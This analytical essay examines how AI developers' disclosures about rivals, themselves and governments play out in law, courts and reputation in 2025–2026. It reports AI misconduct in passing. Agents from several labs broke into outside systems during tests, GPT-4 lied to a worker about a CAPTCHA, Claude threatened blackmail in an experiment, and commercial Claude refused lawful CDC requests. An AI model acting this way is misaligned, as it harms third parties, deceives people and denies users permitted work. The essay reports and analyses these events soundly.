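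Public anger can also lead to factual errors. After the breach, a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company had "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI was still testing it internally. The mistake does little harm in a letter asking for information, but it would matter in a lawsuit, because a company owes different duties to its customers and to strangers whose systems its tests might damage.

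### Accusations of distillation

Hugging Face had evidence from its own servers. Outsiders had much less evidence to assess when American developers accused Chinese competitors of distillation in February 2026.

Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and trained their models on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made similar allegations about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. Liu reported in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that CNN had asked the three companies about Anthropic's claims and received no reply. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's memo either.

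Anthropic presented distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A distilled model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and might then help people with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic added that authoritarian governments could use such models for surveillance and disinformation.

The argument about safeguards is plausible, because a model trained on another model's useful answers won't necessarily learn when that model would refuse. But the number of accounts doesn't show whether these particular models lacked safeguards. Tests like those CAISI later ran on GLM-5.2 could show this, although Z.ai, which built that model, was not among the companies Anthropic accused.

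Anthropic also used the accusation to defend American export controls on advanced chips, which it had long supported. DeepSeek's success in 2025 with relatively little computing power had made people doubt that the controls worked. Anthropic answered that Chinese progress depended on capabilities taken from American models, and that distillation on this scale required advanced chips.

The second part of that argument needs more evidence than Anthropic gave. If a developer can catch up by asking Claude 16 million questions, it may need fewer chips than it would need to make the same progress alone, so distillation could be a way around export controls. The most direct remedy for fraudulent accounts is to check who is opening them, which Anthropic can do without any new law.

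The accusation still gave supporters of the controls an answer to the doubts about DeepSeek. But the United States had restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and officials had national security reasons to continue. They would probably have kept the restrictions without Anthropic's accusation.

Critics accuse the American developers of double standards for complaining that others have copied from them, because they trained their own models on books, articles and websites, often without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Critics also argue that distillation itself isn't dangerous, since developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

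The charge of double standards is strongest against Anthropic's complaint that competitors took its property. It doesn't refute the safety argument, since a copied model without safeguards is equally dangerous whether or not the original's developer behaved well.

### xAI's missing report and the state laws

In July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic researchers criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card, and in September California passed a law requiring one. The timing makes this a good case for testing whether rivals' criticism helps to pass laws, but the bill's records suggest that the criticism had little to do with the law.

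After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study how to regulate frontier models. They published their final report on 17 June 2025. On 9 July, SB 1047's author, Scott Wiener, announced that he was expanding SB 53 to require developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credited the report and developers' existing voluntary commitments. The amended text was dated 8 July, the day before xAI launched Grok 4.

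The day after Boaz Barak criticised xAI on 15 July, an Assembly committee strengthened the bill by adding several requirements, including the audits, but it attributed them to the experts' report. Legislators then weakened the bill over the summer, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and letting developers withhold from the public their assessments of models used in-house. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

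A CalMatters transcript shows Wiener telling the same story about the bill's origins at the hearings. The committee's September analysis mentions neither xAI nor Grok in its account of those origins or its review of the risks. The committee does complain there that system cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which may partly reflect the summer's news. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* lists xAI among the companies that had no duty to reveal how they tested their models, but only alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

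California's Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). With margins that wide, the bill would almost certainly have passed without help from Grok's critics.

The timing is even clearer in New York. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the state's RAISE Act was already waiting for the governor's signature when Wiener expanded his bill. New York's legislators had therefore voted before xAI released Grok 4. The missing card could have influenced only the governor, who signed the act in December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

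Self-disclosure had more effect in California. The committee cited two developers' reports to show that models might escape human control. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 lied to a worker it wanted to hire to solve a CAPTCHA, and Anthropic had reported that Claude threatened blackmail in an experiment. Wiener's announcement quoted the experts' finding that the companies' "own reporting" showed worrying jumps in capability.

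OpenAI's candour about GPT-4 helped SB 53, a bill the company opposed. A developer that chooses to disclose information about its models can't control which laws other people will use that information to support.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging startups. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about why people should fear AI. Sacks had his own interests, as he had made his career investing in startups and belonged to an administration that wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

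Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies.

A company might want to be regulated if the rules would hurt its rivals more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983 how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise too. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.025% of its revenue and hardly notice. A startup with $20 million in revenue would pay 25%, and might close or never launch a competing model.

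Let *k* be what the law costs the large developer and *h* what it gains because its rivals are weaker. If it considers only its own interest, it will support the law when

*h* > *k*.

This condition leaves out the benefit to the public, as did a company's decision to disclose. A self-interested developer would support a law if it hurt rivals enough and oppose it otherwise, whether the law was useless or excellent. The developer's support is therefore very weak evidence that a law is good.

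Sacks's charge does not apply well to SB 53, because the startup in the example is far below the bill's $500 million revenue threshold and would not have to publish a safety framework. Legislators raised that threshold from $100 million while narrowing the bill. Under the same assumptions, a developer just above the $500 million threshold would pay 1% of its revenue, which is still 40 times the share the largest developer would pay. The law may therefore put medium-sized developers at a disadvantage, but they are not the startups Sacks said he was defending.

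The bill came mainly from Wiener, the governor's experts and three advocacy groups that sponsored it, not from Anthropic, which endorsed it in September, after most of the changes. The lobbying easiest to trace in the bill's history came from trade associations that wanted less regulation, and weakening a law to suit the companies it covers is as much regulatory capture as promoting one.

Sacks's argument about fear is stronger. Anthropic's account of the blackmail experiment did reach legislators, and it described the most dramatic result in an artificial scenario. But the committee said that Anthropic's researchers had obtained the result in an experiment. The committee also used OpenAI's results, which is hard to explain as part of a plan by Anthropic.

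### When a self-serving proposal is also sound

Companies sometimes profit from good laws. In the 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, dropped its opposition to international limits on them, expecting to sell the substitutes. The limits still worked, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. DuPont's potential gain would have been a bad reason to reject them.

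A safety law is also partly meant to raise a rival's costs. In the race that Han and colleagues modelled, a developer that skips precautions gets ahead of one that takes them. A law requiring precautions raises costs most for the developer that was skipping them, because the other already pays for them. SB 53 probably required more new work from xAI than from Anthropic, since Anthropic had been publishing system cards and xAI had only just begun. The extra cost to xAI is fair because it had saved money by not doing the work.

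A cost is harder to defend when it has nothing to do with how dangerous a developer is. For example, a small company with a weak model may be unable to afford an audit that a large company with a dangerous model can easily pay for. Rules that exclude competitors because of where they are based or how they distribute their models are also harder to defend, unless there is evidence that these factors make the models more dangerous.

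Three questions help distinguish a sound proposal from one that only serves the company proposing it. Does the rule bind that company? Does it require more than the company already does? Would it have prevented or exposed the problem the company disclosed? The table applies these questions to three proposals.

| Proposal and supporter | Binds the supporter? | Requires more than it already does? | Fits the disclosed problem? |
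| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53's transparency duties, supported by Anthropic | Yes | A little, mainly by making voluntary practices compulsory | Yes, for missing safety documents |
| Wider incident reporting, proposed by OpenAI | Yes | Yes, though OpenAI was already strengthening its monitoring | Mostly, but the definition leaves out some incidents |
| Chip export controls, supported by Anthropic | No, they restrict chip sales to its foreign competitors | No | Weakly, because the accused companies used accounts on Claude |

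Export controls do worst, but they may still be good policy. The case for them must rest on what advanced chips would let China do, which government analysts can judge without relying on Anthropic. Anthropic's accusation of distillation adds little to that case until someone outside the company examines the accounts involved.

A company can also pass all these tests and lobby for a weak law in private. Comparing its public position with the amendments it requests helps to detect this, as people could do in October 2026 when Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked. OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 will be easier to judge once California's legislators turn Newsom's recommendations into a bill. They could widen the definition of a serious incident to include false police reports and attacks on a developer's own systems, and OpenAI would then have to decide whether it still wanted a stronger law.

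## What does disclosure do to the reputation of the company that discloses?

A developer that publicises a rival's failure probably hopes that customers will think worse of the rival and better of the developer. Customers may instead think worse of AI companies in general, including the developer itself.

In 2002 the management researchers Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described this problem as a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource, such as a fishery, that many people use and any of them can damage. An industry's reputation is like this when outsiders can't tell the careful companies from the careless ones. Activists may then boycott the whole industry, and governments may make every company pay. For example, the US government charged all chemical companies a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which of them had filled the dumps.

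Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how much one chemical company's accident cost the others. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone. For each one, they calculated how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations (735 in all) differed from expected prices over the next five days.

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed at least 3,000 people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1%, close to the average loss of about 1.4% for the company that had the accident, measured over the whole period. From 1990 the American industry's trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme that had companies tell their neighbours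 about hazards and prepare for emergencies. Once the programme had begun, the loss to other companies was negligible.

Earlier research had found that members of Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than other companies, and no outsider certified that they followed the rules. Barnett and King think that openness reduced the damage from accidents. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and neighbours who already understood a plant's risks had less to learn from an accident. Accidents at member companies did less damage to the whole industry, but members got no extra protection from accidents at other companies.

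System cards and incident reports could protect AI developers in the same way, by making an escaped agent less surprising. They could also reassure people more than the companies' conduct justifies, as Responsible Care may have done.

A company's reputation sometimes improves when a competitor fails. In *On the tip of the brain*, Paruchuri, Pollock and Kumar studied rivals of the restaurant chain Chipotle after its 2015 E. coli outbreak. Only nearby Mexican restaurants gained in reputation, and only while people still had the outbreak in mind. The researchers think these restaurants gained because the failure came from practices that set Chipotle apart from other restaurants, so customers could avoid the danger by eating at a rival.

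By that reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic risked little when their researchers criticised Grok 4, because no other leading chatbot was calling itself "MechaHitler". The break-ins of July 2026 could more easily hurt other developers' reputations, because several developers ran similar tests on similar agents, and a customer who heard about OpenAI's agents had good reason to wonder about theirs.

### Similar companies and early denials

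*When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) describes three experiments on when a scandal at one brand changes what people believe about another. According to *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects* (Arway, 2019), a master's thesis that builds on their work, this happens only if the scandal brings the second brand to mind and people consider the scandal relevant to that brand. One of Roehm and Tybout's tests used Nike and Reebok, which make similar products. Participants who had first considered the differences between the two thought Reebok less likely to be involved in a scandal like Nike's.

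They also tested what happens when the competitor denies having the same problem, and concluded that "denial will boomerang if no spillover has occurred". A denial may raise suspicion among customers who had none, but it gives customers who already suspect the competitor a reason to change their minds.

Arway describes a food recall that fits this advice. In 2009, salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America led to a recall of more than 3,900 products. The recall did not cover the big brands of jarred peanut butter, but their sales fell anyway. Peter Pan, which had its own contamination scandal in 2007, advertised the changes it had made since then and lost 45% of its sales, while Skippy kept quiet and lost 54%. Two brands are too few to show that the advertising made the difference, since they may have differed in other ways.

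*Mitigating negative spillover effects in a product-harm crisis* goes further than Roehm and Tybout and recommends that competitors proactively distance themselves from the affected brand. AI developers should be wary of this advice, because they may not know whether their own models have done the same thing. When Anthropic reviewed its tests in summer 2026, it found break-ins of its own. If it had answered OpenAI's announcement by saying that Claude had never escaped from a test, it would soon have had to withdraw the statement.

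Anthropic could hardly have hoped that people would overlook its resemblance to OpenAI. Both companies are American, sell much the same product and were preparing to sell shares at much the same time, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Ames (2017), in *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press*, describes research on car recalls which found that negative online talk about a recalled brand also spread to brands not involved in the recall. According to Arway, it spread between brands from the same country and of similar size.

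People may not distinguish between AI systems. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it followed normal procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally.

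The average ratings for chatbot assistants were 2.74 after the harmless story and 3.93 after the harmful one. For human assistants, they were 2.67 and 3.49. The difference between the stories was somewhat bigger for chatbots, but not by enough to rule out chance.

In a second experiment, with 684 people, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. One AI's misconduct still made people think worse of AIs, but one human's misconduct did not make them think worse of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. Familiarity may also explain the difference, since participants had already met thousands of humans and one bad human assistant could hardly change their opinion of humans in general.

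The story was fictional, participants gave their ratings soon after reading it, and the researchers asked about AI systems, not the companies that make them. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, a developer that publishes alarming tests of a rival's model will make some customers warier of the developer's own models.

### When the accusation sticks to the accuser

Individuals who criticise others can become associated with the faults they describe. In *Spontaneous Trait Transference* (1998), Skowronski, Carlston, Mae and Crawford showed participants photographs of speakers, each with the speaker's description of someone else's behaviour. If a speaker described an acquaintance being cruel to an animal, participants later tended to associate cruelty with the speaker. The association lasted, affected how they rated the speaker's character, and appeared even when they had no logical reason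 for it.

The likely cause is that people infer character from behaviour without trying to, and then attribute that character to whoever is in front of them. The first step is well established. *Spontaneous Trait Inferences From Behavior* (Bott, Brockmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 publications covering 13,630 participants and found a moderate to large average effect. It examined inferences about the person who behaved that way, so it supports only the first step.

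A safety researcher who keeps describing competitors' recklessness might therefore come to seem a little reckless. Sticking to specifics would not obviously prevent this, because the effect appeared in experiments even when speakers described conduct without naming the trait. But participants knew almost nothing else about those speakers. People who follow AI already have opinions about Anthropic and OpenAI, and a weak association is unlikely to change those opinions much. Of all the ways disclosure might hurt the discloser, this one has the least evidence that it applies to companies.

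### Admitting a fault first

A company can also disclose its own failure before anyone else does, which researchers call "stealing thunder". *Early COVID-19 Government Communication Is Associated With Reduced Interest* summarises two of the findings on this tactic. In mock criminal trials, a party that revealed damaging information about itself did better than one that waited for others to reveal it. Organisations that did the same were rated more credible.

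The benefit may extend to a company's other products. In an experiment on food sold online, *From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust* (2026) compared a brand that volunteered a drawback of one product with a brand that only praised its product. People who read about the drawback put more trust in a different product from the same brand. They also seemed more willing to buy it, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

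Trust in the brand rose less when the drawback it disclosed was unexpected. This is a problem for AI developers, because customers expect a snack to have drawbacks but do not expect a chatbot to break into another company's computers. Such an admission also has legal consequences that a mock trial does not measure. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is using the company's own count of how many times it lost control.

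### The break-ins of summer 2026

Three developers followed OpenAI in admitting that their models had got into outside systems without permission during tests. Because they disclosed this in different ways, their cases should be a good test of whether disclosing first helps a company's reputation.

| Developer | Date of admission in 2026 | How the case became public | Evidence of the reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
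| Anthropic | 30 July | Anthropic reviewed its own tests and published the result | Press reports of public concern, usually together with OpenAI; no known customer or polling data |
| Meta | 5 August | Meta announced it | No known customer or polling data |
| Google | About 19 September | Google confirmed it after a press report | No known customer or polling data |

If the research on stealing thunder applies here, Anthropic's reputation should have suffered least and Google's most. OpenAI was in a worse position than Anthropic because Hugging Face had disclosed publicly before OpenAI did.

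Press coverage did not distinguish sharply between OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that the two companies "caused a stir" when they announced their break-ins about a week apart. She described the concerns about models going rogue as a response to both announcements, and reported that both companies had paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. City AM also grouped the two together in what it called a series of cyber incidents. Neither article credited Anthropic with finding its own cases.

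Neither article mentioned Meta, which had made its admission a month earlier. Both articles were about the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, so journalists had no particular reason to bring up Meta. The omission is therefore little evidence that Meta's reputation escaped serious harm.

Even if the coverage of Google had been much harsher, it would be hard to say why. Google's case came out seven weeks after Anthropic's, when break-ins were no longer new, and the incidents may also have differed in seriousness. Share prices could help a little, but while Meta and Google's parent company are publicly traded, Anthropic and OpenAI were still private that summer. Barnett and King also found that large companies lost much less from their own accidents, so a single incident might barely affect the share price of a company as big as Google.

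The timing suggests that Anthropic disclosed when it did because OpenAI's announcement had given victims and journalists a reason to look for similar attacks, which probably raised the chance that someone else would expose Anthropic. A company that expects to be exposed gains more and loses less by confessing. Its confession is still useful to the victims, but it is weaker evidence of good character than a confession made with no risk of exposure.

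### Why a safety reputation raises the standard

Huamani contrasted Coxon's resignation with Anthropic's long history of presenting itself as the more responsible developer. Coxon had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing, but OpenAI had put less emphasis on being different.

Part of this follows from ordinary reasoning. Suppose people are 90% sure that one developer is careful and 20% sure that another is, and that 10% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones have a break-in. If both developers have one, then by Bayes' rule, confidence in the trusted developer should fall to about 64%, a loss of 26 percentage points, and confidence in the distrusted one to about 5%, a loss of 15. The trusted developer loses more, but people still trust it far more than the other. A developer that people were unsure about, at 50%, would lose more than either, falling to 17%.

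The calculation does not cover hypocrisy, which makes people angry in a way that carelessness alone may not. Critics can quote Anthropic's own claims against it, as the organisers of the MisAnthropic Statement did. In September, *City AM* mentioned a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the UK's AI Security Institute a new Claude model to test before release. A government spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. A developer that had never promised much testing would probably have attracted less attention for the same omission.

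After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said publicly that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He added that current models posed little risk. His candour may have helped people understand the danger, but it also gave them reason to ask why he was still helping to build the technology.

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* had raised a similar question about both companies in June. Within about two weeks, each had published warnings that AI was advancing too fast for governments and had filed confidentially to sell shares. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model so far. The article suggested that the warnings might be "reputational insurance", which would let a company say later that it had warned everyone, without obliging it to slow down. It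 also acknowledged that both companies might sincerely want rules that bind their competitors too.

The charge is somewhat convincing when applied to general warnings, which are easy to publish, but less so when applied to Anthropic's admission of the break-ins, which exposed the company to blame for specific harm. Warnings may not even work very well as insurance, since the nonprofits that sued both companies in November used such warnings as evidence.

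### Alone over open-weight models

In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

Dario Amodei responded in a blog post that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models. He described less capable open models as "a public good" and said that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do little to hinder hostile governments. He still wanted tighter controls on whatever could make powerful models dangerous, including the sale of advanced chips to authoritarian governments.

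Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, but they signed. Signing did not oblige them to release their best models, so they could support openness in principle without giving up much. Anthropic refused, which left it alone in defending a business model that all three companies used.

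Anthropic's earlier disclosures probably made the refusal look worse. The company had spent months arguing for export controls and accusing Chinese developers of copying Claude, so people who read about the letter could easily assume that Anthropic wanted a ban. By Roehm and Tybout's account, a denial can help when suspicion already exists, as it did here. Amodei's post did not end the criticism, but saying nothing would have left the assumption unanswered.

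Axios also attributed Anthropic's isolation to its manner, reporting that it was more willing than OpenAI to be confrontational even where the two did not differ much. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release, much as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft. But when the White House pointed out a security vulnerability that summer, Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government responded with export controls that forced the Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic may have been right about the vulnerability, but rejecting the government's judgement of its own models was awkward after proposing that officials judge whether models are safe.

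Anthropic had more support among people who build AI than among the companies that employ them. In the same week as Amodei's post, it joined more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies in a petition asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development. Taking a position that those employees share may help a company recruit them, even if it annoys their employers.

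### The November share sale

Axios reported in July that businesses were still paying premium prices for Claude, despite complaints about its cost and restrictions. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and in November it raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public.

We can't tell from the sale whether the criticism did harm, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without it. The effect could be large in dollars and still go undetected. In the years after Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company cost others in the same business about 1.1% of their value. The same percentage of $965 billion would be more than $10 billion.

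Unlike the critics, share buyers want to know how much money Anthropic will make, and a warning that its models are dangerously capable may persuade some of them that it will make a lot. Someone who thinks Anthropic is reckless can still buy its shares, expecting the profits to go to shareholders and most of the risk to fall on other people.

The sale shows that criticism did not leave Anthropic unable to raise money. Smaller losses would show up elsewhere and perhaps later, such as in stricter laws or in court. It would be most useful to know how many customers left after the July admission and how many researchers turned down a job because of Anthropic's safety record, but only Anthropic could have those figures.

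## What happens when a developer exposes a government's demands?

In 2026, Anthropic publicly disclosed a few figures about lost business because it had to convince a judge that the US government was harming it. The government had blacklisted the company the day after Dario Amodei publicly refused to let the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use Claude for two purposes.

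A developer that criticises a rival risks a counter-accusation or a lawsuit. A government can respond in many more ways, since it may be the developer's customer, regulator and investigator at once. It can also classify information, so a developer may learn of a dangerous use that it can't lawfully mention. Often the developer won't know about the use. Anthropic can't see what the department types into Claude, so it could reveal what officials had asked the company for but not how they used the model.

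The public has a stronger claim to know what a government demands of a developer than to know most facts about a company. People can stop using a careless developer's chatbot, but they can't opt out of government surveillance, and they can't vote against a policy they have never heard of. That claim doesn't extend to details of military operations, but a developer can usually describe a contract term without revealing them.

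### How the dispute became public

Most of this history comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

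In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March.

The department itself published the core of its demand. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Amodei published an essay that month calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Meanwhile, unnamed sources were telling reporters about the talks.

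On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

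Amodei (2026) answered publicly two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He explained both refusals and disclosed both threats. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a post that called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the designation, and banned every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that it applied only to their use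 of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

Hegseth confirmed Amodei's account of the demand when he posted that the department wanted "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose. The department had refused to rule out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons by contract, but neither man's statement showed that it planned either.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" and accused them of telling "straight up lies". The Information published the memo on 4 March.

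This accusation deserves less trust than Amodei's public statement. The statement described talks he had taken part in, and the other side confirmed its main point. In the memo, he was judging a competitor's contract just after losing the customer. He knew what the department had demanded of Anthropic, but not necessarily what it had finally accepted from OpenAI.

On 13 March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic against the government, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did so although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI.

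### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's best argument is that elected officials should decide what the armed forces may do, within laws that Congress passes and courts enforce. If a supplier such as Anthropic can forbid a lawful use through its terms of service, it takes over part of that decision, even though it is not accountable to voters.

Michael told the court that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. That would be a serious problem during an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

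Models can also refuse lawful government work without anyone intending it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests bad faith. A military planner could still reasonably worry about a similar refusal in wartime.

Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may decline work it considers dangerous and tell the public why. On autonomous weapons, the reason Amodei gave was that today's models were not reliable enough to choose targets on their own. He also said that the department had turned down an offer of joint research to improve them. A manufacturer is well placed to know where its product fails, and it would be strange to require it to keep quiet about those failures.

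Amodei refused to allow mass surveillance because he thought a "lawful" use requirement offered too little protection. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that this was legal only because the law "has not yet caught up". If he is right, the public has to know about the demand before it can ask Congress to change the law.

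The two arguments conflict less than the posts of 27 February suggest. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the government on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Yet he accepted that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Anthropic agreed that the department could choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Thayer and Anthropic disagreed about whether a company could keep supplying the military while refusing some lawful uses.

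I think the government's argument is a good reason for the department to stop buying Claude, but not a reason to bar a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements, as Hegseth's post would have done.

### Two laws and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The table compares the cases, using the California order and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

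| | California | Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotaging, adding unwanted functions to, extracting data from, or otherwise manipulating covered technology |
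| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the department was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin examined the department's fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. The government then dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried or planned to do so, and noted that the department tests each new model before using it.

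The appeals court in Washington reached a different result partly because the second law is broader. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to do certain things, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that this training would block work it needed done. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

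The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic's refusal or its public statements had provoked the government. This matters to anyone thinking of exposing an official demand, because refusing quietly would have protected Anthropic only if the department was punishing it for speaking publicly.

Lin had good reasons to blame the publicity. The department had worked under the same restrictions for two years, had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and had recorded no supply chain concern before the dispute became public. The whole case for the designation rested on a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote,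 "I think we are very close here".

The timing and terms of Hegseth's threat support the Washington court. He made the threat two days before Amodei's statement and made it conditional on the contract term, and he did not ask Anthropic to keep quiet. However, the argument had already been in the newspapers for weeks when he made it.

Anthropic's refusal probably explains why the department wanted a different supplier, but it doesn't explain why the measures were so broad. A ban covering agencies with no military role, and private business with no connection to defence, looks more like a warning to other companies. When Lin first suspended the measures in March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual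 errors.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Most of the early damage was brief. Eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most within hours of Trump's post. Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended those orders after about four weeks.

Anthropic said in declarations to the court that more than 100 business customers contacted it during those weeks with doubts about working with the company. It also said that one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

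Anthropic also forecast that if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue in 2026. The company was asking for an injunction, so it had reason to make the forecast high, but the government offered no evidence against it. Even a loss of $500 million, a quarter of the lowest reading of "multiple billions", would exceed the whole $200 million agreement, so giving up the department's business would have cost Anthropic much less.

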